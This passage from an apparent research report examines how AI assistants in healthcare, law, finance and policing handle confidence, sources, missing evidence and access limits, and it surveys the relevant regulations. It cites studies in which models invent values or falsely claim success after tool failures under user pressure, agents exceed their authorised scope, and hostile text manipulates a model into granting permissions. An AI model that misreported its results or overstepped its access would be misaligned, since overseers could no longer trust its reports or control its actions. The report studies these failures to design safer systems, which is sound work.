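Words that express confidence are easy to read but imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I'm certain". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure", although most writers would use those two phrases interchangeably. A hospital that uses words to report confidence should choose a few fixed phrases and test how its own staff read them.

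Numbers are more precise, but people may not act on them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people changed their answers. Its effect depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of displaying uncertainty. They divided 192 people with no medical training into four groups and gave each group the same AI answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red.

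| Display | Final answers correct | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One score | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Shaded words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the small differences in accuracy could be chance. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The step-by-step scores made people check less. They opened a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the diagram seemed to explain the answer well enough. If so, a careful-looking display can lead people to skip the checking it should encourage.

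The experiment cannot show which format is best in general because each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty. The estimates were also often overconfident, as they are in many real products. Shading based on token probabilities marks unusual wording as well as doubtful facts.

A passage from the source gives readers something to check, but it can also mislead them. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them CORA's answer and its sources. The physicians rated whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

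Those harmful changes were much more common when a source seemed to support CORA's mistake. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported it. The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so harder questions might explain part of the gap. The result is still a good reason to show Mr B the passages that count against a statement as well as those that support it.

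### Warnings on every answer

Many assistants carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept wrong answers despite these notices. Because the notice is the same for every answer, it cannot help users decide which ones to check, and they probably stop reading it, as approval fatigue would suggest.

Selective warnings have drawbacks too. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers about old records, if the assistant marked every answer below 95% confidence, most of the marked answers would be correct, and Mr B would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If it marked only the 100 answers at 50% confidence, 70 of the warnings would be justified, but it would leave 222 wrong answers unmarked.

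Marking a doubtful answer as uncertain may be better than withholding it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% by refusing to answer would discard over half of a model's valid answers. If the assistant marks doubtful answers instead, users still get those valid answers and can decide which of the marked ones to check.

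Marking some answers as uncertain could make people trust the unmarked ones too much. Kim and colleagues' results are some evidence against this. When the engine was wrong and its answer had no hedge, people who had seen impersonal hedges on other answers were right 32.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. But eight questions may be too few for people to learn to rely on the absence of a warning, and a clerk who uses an assistant every day has much longer to learn.

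### The commercial pull toward confident answers

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. Their average rating for wanting to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant called the system "very non-committal" and said this made it hard to trust. A company that chooses the version users prefer could therefore drop the hedges, even though they make users more accurate.

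Companies also have an incentive to make explanations longer, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise people's confidence without improving their judgment. These experiments don't show that any company has acted on such incentives. But *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* reports that most leading models seldom refuse to answer and make more errors as a result, as one would expect if developers were competing for users who dislike refusals.

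A hospital has different incentives because it pays for the errors. It can require a supplier to report missing items separately, and judge the product by the mistakes that reach insurers rather than by how much the clerks like it.

### When uncertainty displays improve decisions

There is a reasonable case for showing uncertainty to professionals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists signals of certainty among the factors that influenced whether clinicians' trust matched an AI system's ability. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study in which adding confidence scores to AI help made medical diagnoses more accurate.

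However, there is little direct evidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, found only two studies that tested the effect of showing an AI system's certainty. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), medical experts saw uncertainty scores beside a model's readings of blood cell images and still agreed with wrong readings in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those wrong readings had misleadingly low uncertainty scores.

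Explaining an AI's uncertainty to users may not add much. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

The results may be mixed because a display helps only when its estimates separate right answers from wrong ones and the reader can find the truth. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could search the web, but the estimates they saw were overconfident and the questions were very hard. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had better information about the model's confidence but lacked the expertise to act on it. No experiment varied both conditions, so this explanation is still a guess.

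A message about missing evidence meets both conditions more easily than a confidence score. Software can detect with near certainty that it could not open the physiotherapy system, and Mr B can open that system himself. The hospital should put these messages first and show low confidence only for statements that he can check against a record. It should probably not display high confidence at all, because he might then check less carefully.

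The hospital can test the messages by giving clerks practice requests with each of the four problems and recording what they do next. If clerks phone outside clinics when the assistant has only failed to open a system, the wording needs to change, even if they all say the message is clear.

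## What health, legal, financial and public-sector rules require

Rules in several sectors already cover parts of the four requirements, though the hospital would have good reason to limit its assistant's access and report missing evidence even without them. Some rules, such as HIPAA, are older than AI assistants, while lawmakers and regulators wrote others with AI in mind. HIPAA is binding law, but the guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the American Bar Association (ABA) is advisory, as is the joint cyber security guidance of May 2026.

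### Health records and the minimum necessary

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to limit the health information it uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose needs. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that the hospital must write down which groups of staff need which kinds of information. The hospital may let doctors and nurses see a patient's entire record, but its policy must explicitly state and justify any job's need for the whole record. A hospital would find it hard to justify letting an assistant prepare insurance requests through an account that can read everything.

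The standard does not apply when a hospital discloses information to another provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for that purpose. If a surgeon elsewhere takes over Ms A's care and asks for her file, the hospital can send all of it. The exception doesn't cover her MRI request, because HIPAA treats a request for an insurer's approval as payment, not treatment. Nor does the exception cover the hospital's internal use of records, so an assistant that summarises records for Ms A's own doctor still has to follow the hospital's policy on access.

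HHS separates routine disclosures from unusual ones in a way that suits software. For routine disclosures, the hospital can follow a standard protocol, such as the list of fields for knee MRI requests, without reviewing each one. For anything else, the hospital must set criteria and review each disclosure individually. If the insurer then asks for all of Ms A's physiotherapy notes, which the list doesn't cover, the assistant should stop and refer the request to Mr B. He may accept the insurer's judgment about how much it needs, if that is reasonable, because HIPAA also requires the insurer to apply the standard to its own requests. He may also send less.

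The standard also binds "business associates", according to the rule text in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. These are companies that handle health information on a hospital's behalf, which would normally include the company running the assistant or its language model.

HHS last reviewed its guidance in 2013, so it leaves some questions about assistants unanswered. The hospital has to define access by people's roles, but it is unclear whether an assistant takes on the role of the clerk who uses it or needs its own. It is also unclear whether a program that scans a whole record to return three fields has used three fields or the whole record. The safer reading is that the assistant needs its own, narrower role and a tool that fetches only those fields. A separate part of HIPAA, the Security Rule, requires hospitals to give each user a unique identifier and to record activity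 in systems that hold electronic health information. A shared account for the assistant would make both requirements harder to meet.

### Medical advice that a clinician can check

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued in final form in January, concerns software that advises clinicians. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA divides such software into "device" software, which it regulates as a medical device, and "non-device" software, which the law exempts. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

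1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results, radiology reports and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's judgment without replacing it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician need not rely mainly on the software.

The assistant that prepares Ms A's request probably isn't regulated as a medical device, because the law separately exempts administrative software. The hospital might later extend it to advise her doctor on whether she needs a scan. It could still qualify as non-device software if it reads the radiologist's report, but it becomes a device if it analyses the X-ray image itself.

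The last criterion applies to source tracing and missing evidence. The FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software needs, describe in plain language how it works, and summarise the studies that tested it. The clinician should be able to see which guidelines or literature the software relies on, with dates or versions. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or corrupted data. In one of the agency's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the medical record. The agency wants the most relevant details first, to avoid overloading the reader.

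A clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation may still review it badly, as some physicians did in the CORA experiment. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their design works for users, but it sets no minimum result for those tests.

The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the last criterion because the clinician has too little time to review it. The agency says automation bias increases under time pressure, citing a single conference paper from 2004. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not settled which decisions count as "time critical", though the agency's examples help a little. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems may escape regulation, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours will not.

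Covington also notes the agency's silence on AI, which is a problem because an assistant can change after a regulator reviews it. James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), says that the FDA's adaptations so far do not suit technology that evolves by itself. He adds that courts have decided too few cases to show who is liable when a clinician follows an agent's bad advice, although physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards.

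### Lawyers' duties to clients

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules of conduct.

The committee's main confidentiality concern was "self-learning" tools, which learn from what users enter. Such a tool could reveal one client's information when used for another, even if only lawyers at the same firm use it, according to a passage reproduced in Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*. A lawyer therefore needs the client's informed consent before entering that client's information into such a tool. Ezel's *What do the ethics rules require of a lawyer* points out that standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.

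Client consent makes a disclosure permissible but doesn't prevent it. A firm would protect clients better with a tool that doesn't learn from their information. Such a tool can still search a shared index and show one client's documents to a lawyer working for a competitor, a risk that permission filters address.

The committee also expects lawyers to check what a tool produces. Before filing anything in court, they must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts may not have to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate.

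The size of that smaller set matters a lot. If the lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, or 60 bad summaries in a set of 1,000. The committee gave no minimum sample size or acceptable error rate. Its opinion also addresses tools that produce text, so it offers little guidance on an agent that can send letters or file documents.

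### Court sanctions for invented citations

Courts can punish lawyers who don't check the cases they cite. Under the US federal rules, anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), described in Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), two lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

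The penalties for fictitious citations can be serious. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs because three filings contained such citations, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Some courts have spelled out the duty to check citations in more detail. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

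Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, who have no professional body to answer to. Vaquill (2026) examined the database in October and found that 1,492 of its 2,184 cases (68%) came from the United States. Charlotin says his American coverage is especially strong because court information is more accessible there.

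The number of new cases seems to be falling. The database had 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks the total is relatively small.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but by late November it held only 117 from the fourth quarter. At least 33 of the additions were probably older decisions, so the counts for recent quarters may rise as Charlotin finds more. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* tracks only fake citations that feature in a court's decision. Judges may also miss citations of real cases that do not support the argument, which were common in the tests of legal research tools.

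These rules make the person who signs a filing solely responsible for it. No court rule described here requires the software to link a statement to a source passage, although a lawyer could check a filing much faster with such links.

### Financial firms and their agents

Financial supervisors have paid more attention to agents. FINRA (2025), which oversees American brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report in December 2025. The risks it lists include agents acting without human approval, exceeding the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", taking chains of steps that are hard to trace, and disclosing or misusing sensitive data.

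The word "intended" makes this broader than a check on permissions. If a broker tells an agent to reduce a client's risk, the agent may have permission to sell every share in the account, but the broker almost certainly didn't mean that. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, observes that agents lack the tacit knowledge that human employees have. Ruppert also describes agents that firms are beginning to explore, including some that analyse markets and carry out trades with varying levels of human oversight.

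According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA describes keeping logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. These practices would help a firm reconstruct how a bad trade happened. A log of prompts and outputs alone would not show who authorised the trade, so the firm would also need to record the delegation of authority.

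Ruppert states that his observations create no new requirements, and that FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. A firm must therefore supervise work done by an agent, but FINRA has not set a trade size above which a person must give approval. Federal rules also require brokers to keep business communications for years, in a form that nobody can alter or that records every change. Regulators designed those rules for messages between people, and it is less clear how they apply to instructions between agents.

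Other supervisors have also relied mainly on broad duties. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that extend to agents. It would expect firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, and apply controls, such as human oversight, in proportion to that harm. The same year, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan to add rules for AI and would use its existing ones, which make named senior managers answerable for their parts of the business.

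In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, says that the UK regime and Australia's financial supervisor both expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. This expectation gives that person a strong reason to limit the agent but doesn't specify what the limits should be.

### Logs and human oversight under the EU's AI Act

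The European Union's AI Act has more detailed rules on records and human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits or healthcare, and many systems for policing, migration and the courts. If Ms A lived in the EU, a public body's system for deciding whether she could have a scan would probably be high-risk. An assistant that only prepared the request might not be, because the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

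Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor how the system works and notice substantial changes to it. Other articles require the companies that supply such systems and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button. For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

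The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. On that timetable, neither article applies yet.

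Even then, the articles will leave the hardest measurements to others. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a tired official who approves nearly everything might satisfy it on paper. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would help if they also had enough time. Article 12 requires a log of relevant events but does not clearly require the source of each value in a decision, so an agency could have a compliant log and still struggle to explain where a wrong address came from.

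### Police reports drafted with AI

An English assault case shows what can go wrong when officials use an assistant without such controls. A police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it for a victim statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) recounts the case from a Guardian report. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's sentence in place. The case was one of at least 25 that year in which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

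California's SB 524 requires police who use AI to write all or part of an official report to disclose this in the report and name the program. The officer must also sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. Governor Newsom signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which video or audio it drew on. A defence lawyer who obtained the draft could compare it with the signed version to see what the officer had changed. Axon designed its Draft One software to discard the draft, which makes that comparison impossible.

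The law mainly concerns provenance and requires far less than citation support. The police do not have to link each sentence to a moment in the recording or mark parts where the sound was unclear. An officer's signature, like Mr B's approval, does not prove careful reading. Because the law covers official police reports, it might not apply to a victim's statement like the one in the English case.

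### How far practice has moved

Many organisations have given AI more authority faster than they have built the records these rules favour. In an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security managers, published in October 2026, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems reached data and other systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took.

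Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, adds that the survey covered ten markets. About a quarter of respondents said AI had reached data it should not have, and the same share reported an unauthorised action. Some 69% agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. According to Nandakumara, this is because it is hard to define what a new agent should do, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but seldom do.

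Illumio, which calls itself "the breach containment company" (Illumio, 2026), has an interest in these findings because it sells software that restricts which systems can connect to one another. The 70% figure means that these organisations have dropped approval for some decisions, but not necessarily for all. The gap between 84% and 49% is probably the most useful result, because the same people answered a general question and then a precise one.

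TechInformed reports on a smaller survey that asked specifically about agents exceeding their limits. Of 202 managers at large organisations, 65% said an agent had exceeded its intended scope or authorised access, including 36% who had caught the problem before it did material harm. The research firm EMA ran the survey for Cequence Security, which also sells protection for agents. EMA questioned only organisations that were using or evaluating agents, so the results are not directly comparable with Illumio's. Neither survey checked the answers against the organisations' logs.

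A brokerage or public agency among the 51% that cannot audit every action would struggle to show a regulator what its agent had done. Still, it might not be breaking a rule, because most of the rules described here require some records but not complete ones.

### The rules compared

None of these rules requires an assistant to report how confident it is in an answer. The FDA's advice on missing data comes closest. A dash in the table means the rule has no direct requirement or recommendation of that kind.

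| Sector and rule | Authority and halting | Source tracing | Missing evidence and confidence | Access to data and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: HIPAA (binding) | Individual review of non-routine disclosures | Records of activity in systems that hold health data | – | Minimum necessary, except for disclosures to providers, and requests by them, for treatment |
| Health: FDA guidance (advisory) | Software supports the clinician's judgment and does not replace it | Clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | Output shows missing or corrupted data | – |
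| Law: ABA Opinion 512 (advisory) | Lawyer reviews output before filing it | Lawyer checks citations | – | Informed consent before client information goes into a self-learning tool |
| Law: court rules (binding) | Signer answers for the filing | Cited authorities must exist | – | – |
| Finance: FINRA's 2026 report (no new duties) | Warning about agents that act without approval or exceed their authority | Logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | – | Warning about misuse of sensitive data |
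| Public sector: EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 (from December 2027 for listed uses) | People can override and stop the system | Automatic logs of events | Overseers can understand the system's limits | – |
| Public sector: California's SB 524 (binding since January 2026) | Officer reviews and signs the report | Disclosure, first draft and record of the footage used | – | Limits on how suppliers may use police data |

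## How the four requirements help and hinder one another

In a working assistant, the duties on authority, sources, missing evidence and access affect how well one another work, though most sector rules treat them as separate. If the hospital narrows the assistant's access, the assistant finds less evidence and has to stop more often, and the extra stops take up attention that Mr B needs for checking sources.

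### Ms A's request under two designs

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two designs. In the broad design, the assistant can read every record system and send requests without approval. In the narrow design, it can read only scan orders, imaging reports and doctors' notes, and it must ask before it resolves an ambiguity, attaches a record or sends anything. In both, the clerk gives the instruction at 9:10. All figures in this comparison are invented.

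| Step | Broad access, few stops | Narrow access, many stops | What the narrow design gains and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Takes the newer of two drafts | Asks the clerk which draft to use | Costs 2 minutes of staff time; avoids sending the wrong draft |
| Search | Opens 40 documents, including a psychiatrist's letter, and finds the treatment dates | Opens 3 documents and cannot open the physiotherapy system | Exposes 37 fewer documents; misses evidence the insurer needs |
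| Missing dates | Nothing to do | Halts until Mr B finds the record | Costs 80 minutes' delay and 6 minutes of staff time; a person has seen the dates |
| Attachments | Adds the whole physiotherapy file, with a note about Ms A's divorce | Adds three fields after Mr B approves them | Costs 3 minutes of staff time; keeps the session notes from the insurer |
| Submission | Sends at 9:12 | Sends at 11:41, after Mr B reads the request | Costs 5 minutes of staff time; gives him a chance to catch an error |

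The broad design takes two minutes and no staff time, while the narrow one takes two and a half hours and requires 16 minutes of staff time. The insurer approves the scan either way, so a hospital that counted only approved scans would notice the delay but not the exposure of the psychiatrist's letter or the divorce.

The narrow design is not necessarily cheaper when errors are counted either. Suppose, as before, that 2% of requests contain an error costing $2,000, and that each stop costs $5. The broad design loses an average of $40 per request. The narrow design spends $20 on four stops and loses an average of $40 × (1 − r), where r is the share of errors the stops catch. It costs less only if r is above 0.5. Its total is $28 if r is 0.8 and $44 if r is 0.4. The testers in Anthropic's approval study caught far fewer than half of the dangerous commands, so the hospital cannot assume that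 r will be above 0.5. Neither design's total includes Ms A's loss of privacy, because the hospital doesn't pay for it.

### Wrong answers from narrow access

Narrow access is most dangerous when the model receives no clear sign that something is missing. For example, if the record system replaces Ms A's treatment dates with the word "REDACTED" but returns the status "ok", the model may treat the search as successful.

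Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how often this kind of failure leads to a false answer. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool and gave it an unusable result every time. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value that the result didn't support, or blamed a restriction that didn't exist. With typical instructions for a working assistant, no replies were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were dishonest when the tool blacked out the value for lack of permission and still returned "ok". That count includes replies that repeated the blacked-out text as the answer, which would do less harm than an invented date.

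Sethi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding one sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. Across all types of failure, dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The main model they tested is old, but they found the same weakness in three others. They also examined the standard instructions of nine agent frameworks, and none covered what the model should do when a tool fails.

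User pressure can lead an AI assistant to make false reports even when the failure is obvious. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, including 20 where the system had denied permission. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that had not happened. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, but close to zero when the user applied no pressure or was only in a hurry. This probably explains why Sethi and colleagues, whose questions applied no such pressure, saw almost no false replies after a declared error.

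Requiring a report with four parts (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut false claims of success to 0.8% and raised the share of useful replies from 74.9% to 98.8%. Every task involved a failed tool, so the experiment did not test whether the format would make models report failure when a tool has worked.

An insurer's form with a compulsory yes-or-no box for physiotherapy creates the same pressure. The hospital should let the assistant leave the box blank and have the sending tool reject the form until a person fills in the box.

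### Refusals and citations that reveal records

An honest report of missing evidence can reveal private information. Saying "A record exists, but you may not read it" reveals a great deal if the record belongs to an addiction clinic. Under the US federal rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, any refusal to disclose addiction treatment records must avoid revealing that an identified person has been diagnosed or treated. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets the record holder explain that the rules restrict such records in general, but not that they restrict a particular patient's records.

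MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, notes that a server may return "not found" instead of "forbidden" to avoid confirming that something exists. Doing the same with a treatment record protects it but wrongly suggests to the assistant that there is no record, so the assistant could tell Mr B that "she has had no treatment".

The hospital can avoid both problems by reporting what the task allowed the assistant to search. The statement "This task covers imaging reports, doctors' notes and physiotherapy records. Other records may exist" is true for every patient, so it reveals nothing about Ms A. "The assistant cannot open the physiotherapy system" is safe for the same reason, as long as the system refuses before it looks her up. The hospital can record the exact reason for a refusal in a log that only an auditor may read. However, Mr B will sometimes not learn of a record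 that would have helped.

Citations can also leak private information. A reference to "letter from Dr C, psychiatry, 3 October" reveals that Ms A sees a psychiatrist, even if the link won't open for the reader. Deleting only the reference would leave a statement that nobody can trace, so it is better to withhold the statement as well, unless someone with authority over the letter approves its release.

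Vaguer wording is a poor compromise between privacy and completeness. *SD-RAG* (2026), which presents a system for removing sensitive details from retrieved text, found that summaries improved privacy only modestly and made answers much less complete. In one of its examples, the question is what offence John Doe committed, and the answer "A man did not pay for his parking spot" omits his name but still reveals the offence. Source tracing can make the problem worse, since *LeakDojo* (2026) reports that methods for keeping answers faithful to their sources may also increase the risk of leaks.

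### Halts that wear people out or lose the work

An assistant that must be highly confident to proceed will halt often. With a 95% threshold in the earlier example, Mr B would have to check 600 of the 1,000 answers. Most of them would be correct, so he might well start to approve the wrong ones too. A stricter threshold can reduce the errors the assistant makes on its own but increase the errors Mr B lets through.

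A halt can also go wrong after the person reviewing the action has made the right decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents complete approved actions and stop rejected ones. Three models each handled 100 retail cases, once with approval and once with rejection. No rejected action went ahead, but seven of the 300 approved cases remained unfinished. In several of these, the model asked for confirmation again instead of acting.

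The software around the models caused larger failures. In 336 of 672 runs of certain branching workflows, the agent framework CrewAI kept a record of the approval after a pause but never ran the approved step. The 672 runs repeated 42 tasks under conditions designed to test pausing, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower. Repairing the scheduling code fixed all 336 failures. Conversely, 4 of 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n carried out the action after the person had chosen "Reject".

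If this happened to Ms A's request, Mr B would see "approved" at 11:40 and have no reason to suspect that the request had not been sent. Each added halt is another point where this kind of fault can occur. The hospital should therefore treat the request as finished only when the insurer's reference number arrives.

### How tighter limits reduce approvals

Limits on data and actions can also save attention, because people don't need to approve actions that software can already establish are safe. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, using AgentDojo, the set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They compared an agent that needs approval for every consequential action with three that use data labels, and counted the approvals needed across all completed tasks. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini were as follows.

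| Design | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Approval only when labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data from the planning model | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the rules | about 17 | 59.1% |

The designs completed a similar share of tasks when approvals were unlimited. Prudentia, the researchers' own system, needs fewer approvals because its planning model receives the labels and rules in advance and can look for a way to do the task within the rules. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email and let the agent do all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a malicious instruction in the email has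 also approved the actions that follow from it.

Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals without testing real reviewers, and assumed that people would decide correctly each time. Their labels protect against hostile text but not against a model's own mistakes, so the hospital would still need Mr B to read the final request.

Provenance can speed up that reading. The approval screen could show where each value came from, so Mr B could spend most of his time comparing the model's summary of the examination with the doctor's note. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the labels and origin of data, but leave the design of such screens to future work.

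Fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful decisions. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. Total time, including the time to set the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. When a prompt did concern an overreaching action, people with standing rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who saw a prompt for every action. The comparison is not quite fair, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the 66.8% figure leaves out some of the most cautious decisions. Still, the result does not support the hope that people will use the attention they save to examine the remaining prompts more closely.

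### One more permission, for one purpose and a short time

A clear report of missing evidence lets Mr B solve the problem without opening the whole physiotherapy system to the assistant. Because the report names the system and the fields, he can grant something equally specific:

> For the knee MRI request of 5 November, Mr B has granted permission to read the start date, last session and outcome in Ms A's physiotherapy record. The permission can be used once, before 10:45.

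He can grant this only if he may read those fields himself and the hospital lets him delegate that right. If the missing item might be in a system whose records are secret, the assistant should send its request to the clinic that runs the system, because asking Mr B could reveal that a record exists.

Sharma and Grossman describe four ways that AC4A, the framework that arranges permissions in trees, can handle a refusal. The agent can ask the user for permission, look for a way to avoid the blocked resource, or have a model work out the missing permission and wait for approval. In the fourth mode, which they call "YOLO", a model grants the permission automatically. They consider this mode insecure because hostile text could manipulate the model into granting the refused permission.

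Extra permissions also need to end. In AC4A, they last until someone removes them, and Sharma and Grossman warn that an agent allowed to change one calendar event could later delete another on the same date. Suppose the hospital's assistant needs to read the physiotherapy records of 20 more patients each day and keeps every permission. After 50 working days, it can read the records of 1,000 patients, though it needs only one at a time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend revoking extra permissions as soon as the subtask is finished.

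Asking again for every record would bring back approval fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who, tired of prompts, permanently lets an agent use its file search tool for work in a sales folder. The permission covers the whole tool, so the agent can later search the user's private files and email them out. The paper's system, Conleash, reuses an approval inside the sales folder but prompts the user again when a search goes outside it. The hospital could let one approval cover a second look at the same three fields for the same request, but not the session notes.

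Zhou and Zhang also note that when an action is delayed, the conditions under which a person approved it may no longer hold. Deng and colleagues tested this with a banking agent that was allowed to make a transfer only if enough money stayed in reserve. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the software made the transfer anyway in all four approved cases. Software should therefore check the conditions when it uses a permission as well as when it receives one.

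Even a careful grant involves a choice, because more than one minimal set of permissions may be enough for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had more than one minimal set, as did 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternatives always authorised different operations. For example, Ms A's treatment dates might be in both the physiotherapy record and the billing system, and access to either would be enough. A person has to decide which exposure is less harmful. Broad risk levels may not help much, since Microsoft's scale gave the same level to a grant that reached 11 functions and another that reached 355.

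### Widening authority after a good record

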